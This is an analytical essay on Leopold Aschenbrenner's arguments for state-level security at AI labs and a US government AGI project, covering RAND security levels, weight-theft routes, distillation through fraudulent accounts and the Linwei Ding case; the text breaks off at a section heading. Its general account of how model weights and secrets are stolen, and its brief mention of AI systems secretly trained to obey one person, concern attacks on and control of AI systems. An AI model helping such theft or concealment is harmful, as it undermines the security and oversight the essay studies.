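# Aschenbrenner's case for state-level AI lab security and a national AGI project, and its critics

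## The claim that weak lab security would hand AGI to China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness, a series of essays on where artificial intelligence was heading and what the United States should do about it. He expected that by about 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research. AI systems would then take over that research and set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid advance from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. He thought a country that reached superintelligence a year or two before its rivals could dominate them militarily.

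Aschenbrenner based two policy claims on this forecast. The first, which he argues in the essay "Lock Down the Labs", is that American AI labs protect their work so badly that they will hand AGI to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The second is that the US government will and should take charge of building superintelligence, in an effort he calls The Project. On the day the series came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him on both claims in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours.

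### Aschenbrenner, OpenAI and the fund

Aschenbrenner grew up in Berlin, graduated as valedictorian from Columbia University at 19, and worked for a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed. He then joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems whose work humans can no longer check.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he wrote a memo to colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders, saying the company could not protect its models and methods from foreign spies. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he said, he sent the memo to members of the board. According to him, human resources then gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying about CCP espionage was racist. When OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, it told staff that he had leaked information. He said the leak was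 a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because he had already been warned over the memo.

OpenAI denies the connection. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The same article revealed that in early 2023 a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from a staff discussion forum, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but kept the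 news from the public on the grounds that the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. The company did not inform the FBI either. Its executives took the hacker for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to another state, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter.

After OpenAI, Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, also named Situational Awareness, with money from the technology investors Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Critics see a conflict of interest because he urges the country to build enormous AI data centers while his fund invested in companies that supply and run them. The fund also held a stake in Anthropic, one of the labs whose security is at issue, according to Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*. The objection has more force against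 his forecasts of growth than against his case for secrecy, because strict security slows a lab down and a government takeover could cost its shareholders dearly. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that an investor would have to get nationalization right. The fund's later losses reflect on his handling of risk, but hardly at all on whether AI labs can keep a secret. In July 2026 its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion after heavily leveraged bets on chip and data center stocks went wrong, according to Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*.

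### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner wants to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, which need protection on different schedules. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training better or cheaper.

Aschenbrenner concedes that a model's weights matter little until the model is powerful, and that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. But if China stole an AGI, it would skip all the spending and research behind it. He argues that a lab expecting AGI in three or four years has to start on security at once, because defending weights against a state requires new hardware and differently designed data centers, which take years to develop. A lab that starts late will have to choose between pressing on with a model that China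 can steal and halting until its defenses are ready.

Algorithmic secrets are more urgent, because the labs are discovering them now. In 2024 AI developers worried about the "data wall", the point at which they would run out of internet text to train on. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to get past it with some new method, probably based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success), self-play or model-generated data. Only those who had that method could go on to AGI. Until about 2022 rivals could read about such advances in published papers. The leading labs have since stopped publishing them, which for the first time gives rivals a great deal to steal.

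Aschenbrenner argues that the labs' secrets would be easy to steal. He says thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important ones, with next to no background checks or internal barriers, although perhaps a few dozen at each lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. An employee could leave with the main ideas in his head. Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper with offers of senior jobs. He contrasts the labs' weak security with what intelligence services have done elsewhere. They have taken over iPhones knowing only the phone number, sabotaged a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no connection to the internet, and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Google DeepMind, which he thought was probably the best protected of the labs, had rated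 itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4 that corresponds to the think tank RAND's security levels. Only level 4 would give a lab any real chance against the most capable states.

Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just before the intelligence explosion. If an American lab trained a model that could do the work of its own researchers, and China copied the weights, China could also run thousands or millions of automated researchers. That would erase the American lead in AI development, however far behind China had been the week before.

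Aschenbrenner cares about the lead partly for safety, a reason that national security writers tend to leave out. With a lead of one to two years, the leading country can pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems do what their makers intend, or to build defenses against the new weapons they have invented. A lead of one to two months is too short for either, so both sides would race through the most dangerous stage, each afraid that the other would skip the precautions.

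### What a lead is worth

To quantify the value of the secrets, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He estimates that better algorithms make training more efficient by about 0.5 OOM a year. That is a factor of about 3.2, so each year's methods get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power the previous year's needed. At this rate the gain over two years is tenfold, so a lab with a two-year lead in algorithms can match a rival whose cluster is ten times larger. His upper figure of a hundredfold needs four years, or fewer if one counts what he calls "unhobbling", the gains from teaching a model to use abilities it already has.

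He compares this with export controls. The United States bans the sale of the best AI chips to China, at a large cost to American firms, and he guesses that the ban roughly triples the price of computing for Chinese labs. A factor of three is 0.48 OOM, slightly less than one year of algorithmic progress. On his numbers, a leak of one year's algorithmic advances would cancel the whole effect of the chip controls.

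The value of a short lead depends on how fast the field is moving. Aschenbrenner thinks that automated researchers could do a decade of work in a year, which would turn 0.5 OOM a year into 5. Worked out for several leads, his rates give the following:

| Lead | Equivalent advantage in computing power at the normal pace | At ten times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 7 times |
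| 6 months | 1.8 times | about 300 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 100,000 times |

A two-month lead hardly matters at the normal pace of AI progress. Aschenbrenner argues that during an intelligence explosion it might bring a large military advantage but would still leave almost no time to check whether the systems are safe, which makes a close race so dangerous.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only converts a lead in time into an equivalent in computing power. It is not evidence that labs with tight security would have a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner assumes they would because he thinks American scientists are far ahead and Chinese labs had done well mainly by building on open American work such as Meta's Llama models. Others already saw the gap as smaller. In July 2024, The Star described Chinese systems as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones.

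### Would rivals find the secrets anyway?

Patel challenged this assumption. If the breakthrough is simple enough to write on a napkin, he asked, why would the Chinese not work it out for themselves? And if it depends on the intuition of a few gifted researchers, what is there to copy? Aschenbrenner answered that a new method has three layers: a basic idea that takes a minute to explain, many details that decide whether it works, and the practical skill of running a huge training job. He expected Chinese engineers to pick up the last of these on their own. Patel asked why they could do that but not work out the new method. Aschenbrenner began his answer with "I don't know" and then turned to the German atomic bomb project.

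In the autumn of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, finished measurements suggesting that graphite could serve as a nuclear reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him to keep the result secret. Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper, but he did not publish. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to work. The Germans had no American figure to check against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner holds that this mistake doomed their project.

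The story shows that a single unpublished number can matter. But secrecy worked there because the Germans had made a measurement error that Fermi's paper would have corrected. If Bothe had measured correctly, the silence would have gained the Americans very little. Patel told a different story about the bomb, which suggests that secrecy matters less. Soviet scientists told Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw their project, that they could improve on the American design, but he made them copy the stolen one. Patel saw this as an example of a common pattern, in which the state of a technology makes the next step visible to everyone working on it and several teams take it at about the same time. Several people invented the light bulb at around the same time, for example.

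Aschenbrenner replied that two years would make all the difference. Patel doubted that the gap would be two years. Aschenbrenner said even six months or a year would make a huge difference, because a year of an intelligence explosion might separate a system at human level from one vastly above it. This is a fair answer about the value of a lead, and the table above supports it, but it doesn't address the doubt about parallel invention. If a rival can find the method within a few months, perfect security gains only those months, and they matter a great deal only if they fall during the explosion.

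### The Linwei Ding case

As evidence that theft was already under way, Aschenbrenner cited Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google whom US prosecutors had indicted in March 2024. Ding copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account without Google noticing. He uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the meantime, a Chinese company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan, planning to reproduce Google's computing platform in China.

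Ding's case looked weaker as an example of state espionage after it went through court. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts but kept the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that there was no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the files (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). At most, Ding had come to hope he could make money from the government. Chhabria wrote in the ruling that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial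 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Prosecutors also won only a short sentence. On September 1 Chhabria gave Ding one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US government has been sterner than the court. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported that in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him.

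The Ding case partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument and partly weakens it. Ding, an engineer with no training as a spy, removed hundreds of confidential files over a year from a company that Aschenbrenner rated among the best defended, which is the weakness Aschenbrenner described. But Ding took plans for infrastructure, not model weights or a new training method, and his lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell any of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The trial produced no evidence that what he took improved any Chinese AI model.

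### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that within 12 to 24 months the labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and leak them to the CCP. That period ended in June 2026.

The best candidate for such a breakthrough came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner had predicted that something very close to this would get labs past the data wall. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly in mathematics and programming, and made its weights free to download. Chinese labs have stayed close since. In late 2026 the best openly available models are Chinese and trail the American frontier by some months, though the true gap is probably wider because American labs also hold stronger models that they have not released.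 Even so, the lead of several years that Aschenbrenner expected from well-kept secrets did not appear.

China did get the breakthrough, well within the window. That doesn't show the breakthrough leaked, because a rival can catch up in at least four ways, and only one of them is theft.

Independent work explains a good deal of R1. DeepSeek published its method, which was to give a model problems whose answers a program can check, have it try each one many times, and reinforce the successful attempts. The reinforcement learning algorithm came from a paper DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. OpenAI also helped by announcing, when it launched o1, that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, though it kept the details secret. That finding is the top layer of Aschenbrenner's scheme, the idea that fits on a napkin. Patel's doubts look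 well founded in this case.

Distillation is harder to assess. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the ability without the weights or the recipe. In January 2025 OpenAI said that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied deliberately copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained some AI-written text. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less to copy than the accusation might suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. These accusations come from competitors with commercial reasons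 to make them, but they include numbers and a described method.

If they are right, Aschenbrenner's plan has a gap. Distillers get in as paying customers, so guards, vetted staff and a data center cut off from the internet would not stop them as long as the lab sells access to the model. The lab would have to check who its customers are and watch how they use the model. Distillation is also some evidence against the worst suspicions, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption, which Aschenbrenner quotes, that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Companies with Claude's weights on their own servers would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts to query it, though Chinese intelligence could have the weights and not share them.

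That leaves theft itself, for which there is little public evidence beyond Ding's files and the forum posts that a hacker copied from OpenAI in 2023. Neither case shows a training breakthrough or a set of weights reaching a Chinese lab. It is unclear how reassuring this is. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year because the company chose not to report it. According to Aschenbrenner, Ding came under suspicion only because he did careless things such as promoting his startup in China. A competent intelligence service would avoid such mistakes, and a researcher who changed employers with a method in his head would leave no trace. The speed of Chinese progress does not settle the matter either, because published ideas, distillation and good engineering would produce much the same record with or without a few stolen details.

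## What it takes to keep a state from stealing a model, and what it costs

Aschenbrenner called RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) the best public source on what it would take to protect an AGI from a state. Sella Nevo and five colleagues worked out how attackers could steal a model's weights and which defenses would stop them. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

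RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), access to supposedly isolated data or networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human spying. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. A strong defense against one group does nothing against the others, so a lab has to defend against all nine.

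The experts also rated how feasible each method was for different kinds of attackers. Eight of the 38 were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. A company that prepares only for criminals may never have thought about those eight methods.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by what they can spend on a single operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL).

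| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | SL3 |
| States, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
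| The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The 1,000 people in the top class have expertise years ahead of anything public and use infrastructure and access their state has built over decades. Even the most capable states run only a handful of such operations, though they can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year.

At SL3, a lab lets few people near the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. It watches for threats from insiders and has two independent layers of security, so one failure doesn't expose the model. SL4 requires four layers. At critical points the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware, and it uses special chips that protect the weights even while the model is running. SL5 requires eight layers and the same protection as top secret intelligence. The lab supervises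 everyone who enters and keeps the weights off any outside network, except for the copies that serve customers. If a critical system breaks, it stays down until staff can fix it without connecting an outside device.

From SL4 upward, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are short. At one megabit per second, for example, one terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

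### Where Aschenbrenner goes further than RAND

RAND supports Aschenbrenner on the main technical point. It wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the measures would take years, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to implement them all.

Aschenbrenner goes further, citing an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal an AGI's weights after an all-out private security effort if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. RAND gave no such estimate and left government action out of its scope. A government project is also much more than help with vetting staff or testing defenses, so it needs a separate argument. RAND matched defenses to attackers and left others to decide which models need SL5.

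RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, which would mean Aschenbrenner is asking for far too much. Others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation, in which case even his program would fail. RAND gives some reason to take the pessimists seriously, reporting that many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

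Aschenbrenner says Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0, which is a fair reading of a vague document. The May 2024 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* labels level 0 "Status quo" and defines it as industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication and basic limits on access, but it does not say outright that Google had nothing stronger. The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* also took the label to mean that Google was at level 0, which surprised its author, who had assumed Google was already at level 2 or 3.

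But a company at level 0 could have anything from very weak protection to a solid SL2, because Google equated its level 1 with roughly RAND's SL3. Even SL2 would leave the company open to a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, as Linwei Ding had shown.

### Secrets are harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2024 study left out algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner considered more urgent to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that draws on 20 experts. They list 44 ways to steal such secrets, 38 of which carry over from the work on weights. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder and getting a researcher to reveal secrets in conversation.

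An employee can explain a secret over the phone, so limiting how fast data can leave a building does little to protect it. The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing up the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At the second of the report's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments. At the fourth, the lab separates compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. At the fifth, nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the secrets ends, and some staff may have to live on site. Compartmentalization fits poorly with AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top two levels might require government support.

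Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about what companies can do alone. He pointed out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though their employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He took this as evidence that labs could resist ordinary economic espionage, but did not claim that they could stop a state's best effort. The 2026 report supports him on the value of cheap measures. Several attack methods that work even for amateurs, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, succeed mainly because the defender has been careless.

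### Progress toward SL5

In August 2026 RAND revised its view that SL5 was out of reach, at least for data centers that run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for these facilities, which RAND says can be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proof to check the most critical components. The operator has to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect a model during training, and they are poorly suited to running a public chatbot.

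*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the rest of a lab's work. It is the first draft of a standard from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on work that a lab must start years ahead, such as work on buildings and chips.

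Under the draft, a lab would do its research on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights there in sealed enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. It would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Today's chips are also not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and chipmakers do not design commercial products to withstand physical attack. The task force has not settled whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government.

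The schedule for protecting models is tight. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Aschenbrenner warned that a lab could build a model worth stealing before it has the means to protect it.

### How secure the labs are now

The labs do not publish RAND security levels for themselves. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. That estimate fits Anthropic's stated aims. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced a security standard that ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* describes as protection against theft by non-state attackers.

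Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps that standard. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial version of Anthropic's announcement, suggests that the company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cites RAND as saying that robust protection against states is not yet possible, but RAND said that only about SL5, and SL4 is supposed to stop most standard state operations.

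Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its levels more closely to AI research. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Aschenbrenner most fears losing the second kind of model, and would want the equivalent of SL5 for it. Google can also provide less security than it recommends if its protection matches what other companies give similar models.

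Recent incidents suggest that even SL3 may be a generous estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its systems and used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The route had been open for several weeks, though nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. In the talk *Security*, a speaker at the research organization FAR.AI said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though the practice was declining. RAND rules out this practice from SL2 upward.

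The data centers have weaknesses too. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that had circulated inside the Trump White House about the new American facilities.

### What AI does to levels set in 2024

RAND defined its attackers by how many skilled people they have and how much they can spend. AI lets attackers do more with fewer people and less money. Ten criminals with AI agents may now be able to do work that once took a hundred people. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic described attackers who had used its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concluded that AI had collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state operations and individuals.

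SL3 still means protection that stops crime syndicates, but the measures RAND thought sufficient for that in 2024 may no longer be enough. RAND warned that its feasibility ratings could change substantially. The top class of attackers is harder to imitate, because AI agents do not give a gang a state's legal cover, its ability to intercept communications or its spies inside a company. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

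The hacking ability of AI models has also made their weights more worth stealing. Because of Mythos 5's hacking ability, Anthropic offers it by invitation only. Fable 5, the generally available version, has the same weights with broader filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Someone who copied the weights would get the model without the filters. Aschenbrenner could say in 2024 that losing GPT-4 would hardly matter, but that is no longer true of the best models.

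### What strict security would cost

The obvious objection to these measures is that they would slow the labs down. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. The experts in the 2026 study hardly disputed this. Both those who wanted strong security and those who stressed the expense accepted that it was expensive and that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

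Safety research would slow down too. Thiergart and colleagues say interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights. Researchers would have to do it inside the enclaves, where every new piece of code must be tested and signed before it can run. Outside criticism would also become harder. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI called sharing a safety document with outside researchers a leak, and the regime he recommends would give a lab much stronger grounds to forbid such sharing.

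Labs would also lose people. Researchers who can easily find work elsewhere may not accept travel bans, constant monitoring or housing on site, and government-style vetting could exclude many foreign scientists. Labs would lose revenue too, and so have less to spend on research, because it is hard to isolate a model and still keep it online at all times, as customers expect. Thiergart and colleagues expect this cost to shrink, because a lab close to automating AI research would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it.

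Aschenbrenner replies that a slowdown affects a single lab differently from the country. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own may lose to its competitors, so none of them wants to go first. If every lab accepted it, America would keep 90% of its speed and its lead in methods. The collective-action problem is real, since Google says in its policy that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. But the 10% figure is Aschenbrenner's own illustration, and RAND's top security levels could easily slow labs more. He also compares the slowdown with the worst case, in which rivals steal everything at once and America keeps no lead at all.

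His second reply is that the government will demand strict security anyway once it understands what is at stake, and that labs starting from nothing will then lose far more time than labs that have prepared. RAND's long lead times support this for buildings, chips and vetting, but they don't show that researchers must work under the strictest rules years in advance. The task force plans to build the parts that take longest early and put off most of the measures that slow daily work until a lab decides that it needs SL5.

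Some people argue that America could lose its secrets and still stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner thinks this is too risky, partly because China may be able to build larger data centers. Weak security would also let Russia, Iran and North Korea steal the same models, even if America stayed ahead of China.

### An illustration of when security pays

Whether security leaves American labs with a larger expected lead depends partly on the size of the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that security slows the labs by 10% for three years, which sets them back 0.3 years. Suppose also that it fully prevents a leak that would otherwise erase the whole lead. If the lead is *L* years and the chance of such a leak without the security is *p*, the expected lead is (1 − *p*) × *L* without the security and *L* − 0.3 with it. Security gives the larger expected lead when *p* is greater than 0.3 / *L*.

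The last column of the table assumes a lab accepts the slowdown only for the final six months before AGI, and so loses 0.05 years. In that column, *p* is the chance of a leak during those six months.

| Lead without a leak | Security pays if the chance of a leak exceeds (three-year slowdown) | Security pays if the chance of a leak exceeds (six-month slowdown) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15% | 2.5% |
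| 1 year | 30% | 5% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 3 months | Never | 20% |

With a three-month lead, the three-year slowdown would lose more time than the whole lead. Security would also be imperfect in practice. If it prevented only half of the leaks, every threshold would double, and the three-year slowdown would no longer be worthwhile for a six-month lead either. However, the formula treats every month of lead as equally valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead too short to allow a pause for safety is worth very little, so the formula understates the harm from a leak that destroys a long lead.

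Aschenbrenner's argument for early, strict security assumed a lead of years. If the real lead is closer to six months, slowing research by 10% for three years is worthwhile only if a ruinous leak is more likely than not. Measures that barely slow research remain easy to justify, and so does a short clampdown just before AGI, if the labs have already built the facilities for it. But a late clampdown would mainly protect the weights, because the algorithmic secrets would be exposed until then.

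## Whether the US government should run AGI development

In *The Project*, another essay in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He also considers such a project the least bad way to build superintelligence. He says that the prediction is his main claim, and that a project is inevitable whether or not it turns out to be a good one.

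Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will step in could come true even if he is wrong that it should, since governments sometimes take over things they should leave alone. But the forecast affects what to do now. If the government will step in anyway, he argues, it should do so a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that it has time to secure the labs and prepare its officials. If it waits until the explosion has begun, he says, China will already have the labs' secrets.

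### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects a national AGI project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than the Manhattan Project. He doesn't expect the military to employ AI researchers directly, though he doesn't rule it out. He expects the labs, the big cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge into it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He told Patel that the government might also claim the companies' computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defense.

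This would give companies a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished bomb. Aschenbrenner also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about it, so he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner would also bring other democracies into the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it applied its experience building bombers to the 707 airliner.

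Aschenbrenner bases the forecast largely on the early weeks of Covid. In late February 2020 officials were still playing down the virus, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a similar turn once AI does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems by itself, or once the government discovers Chinese spies in the labs.

### Why he wants the government in charge

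Aschenbrenner's first reason is security, which he says alone makes a government project necessary. RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require the government's help, and he adds that only the government can defend data centers against physical attack.

Aschenbrenner's second argument concerns the chain of command. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and thinks no chief executive should control it. An executive might use it to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would be doing most of their work. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-tested institutions over new designs. The American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept it in check.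 The labs' own safeguards, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Third, a single project could slow down for safety. A lab that pauses by itself may lose to another American lab, even if the United States is far ahead of China.

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that a government project would handle a crisis better than startups would, though he is not confident that it would decide well. For example, safety tests on a new system might be ambiguous, and a three-month delay might help, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks decisions like this resemble those made in war more than regulation, which takes years of hearings and expert consensus.

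Much of the case for a government project depends on AI progress being very fast. Aschenbrenner concedes that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly. He also told Patel that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when America had no rival of comparable power, the government could have been less involved.

### Patel's objections

Patel thought that a government with superintelligence might be at least as dangerous as a company with it, because the state already has a monopoly on violence. He asked why the US should give the technology to a top-down government if the point of beating China is to stop a top-down system from winning. He noted that Donald Trump was the most likely president in 2025, and said he would be as worried about Trump having a one-year lead in superintelligence as about Altman having one. He preferred that several companies sell AGI widely, so that its benefits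 would spread as those of the Industrial Revolution had.

Aschenbrenner replied that the cost of the clusters would leave at most two or three companies competing, and that one might get far enough ahead to dominate the others. He also argued that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving each company an arsenal. Patel answered that American institutions had almost broken several times, and that dictatorship has been the norm in human history. He added that surviving 80 years with nuclear weapons does not show that the risk was low.

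Aschenbrenner's point about coups also weakens his case for trusting government institutions, which depend on people who can refuse an order. If AI would let a chief executive do without loyal employees, it would also let a president do without loyal officers. He told Patel that developers should train AI systems to follow the constitution, as soldiers must. That could work, but only if the training succeeds and outsiders can check that nobody has secretly trained the systems to obey one person. Two centuries of experience with human officials provide little evidence about whether either condition would be met.

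Patel also doubted that merging rival labs in the middle of a race would speed them up. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google had merged its AI groups Brain and DeepMind, and that the combined group was doing well. Patel replied that both groups already belonged to Google and had merged at a much earlier stage. The two men agreed more about Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid private companies to develop Covid vaccines. Patel thought it was the only part of the government's Covid response that had worked, and Aschenbrenner said The Project would look much like it.

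Patel asked why the owners of superintelligence and robot factories would trade with people who had nothing to offer them. Aschenbrenner said he did not know how the economic distribution would work and that it would be "rough".

Patel wanted to wait for better evidence of how fast AI would advance, because nationalization is hard to undo. Aschenbrenner did not want to nationalize immediately either, and he expected the government to act too late. By the end they were arguing mainly about the form of control. Patel could accept officials helping with security and approving each new training cluster, as long as several companies kept competing.

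### Support for a national project

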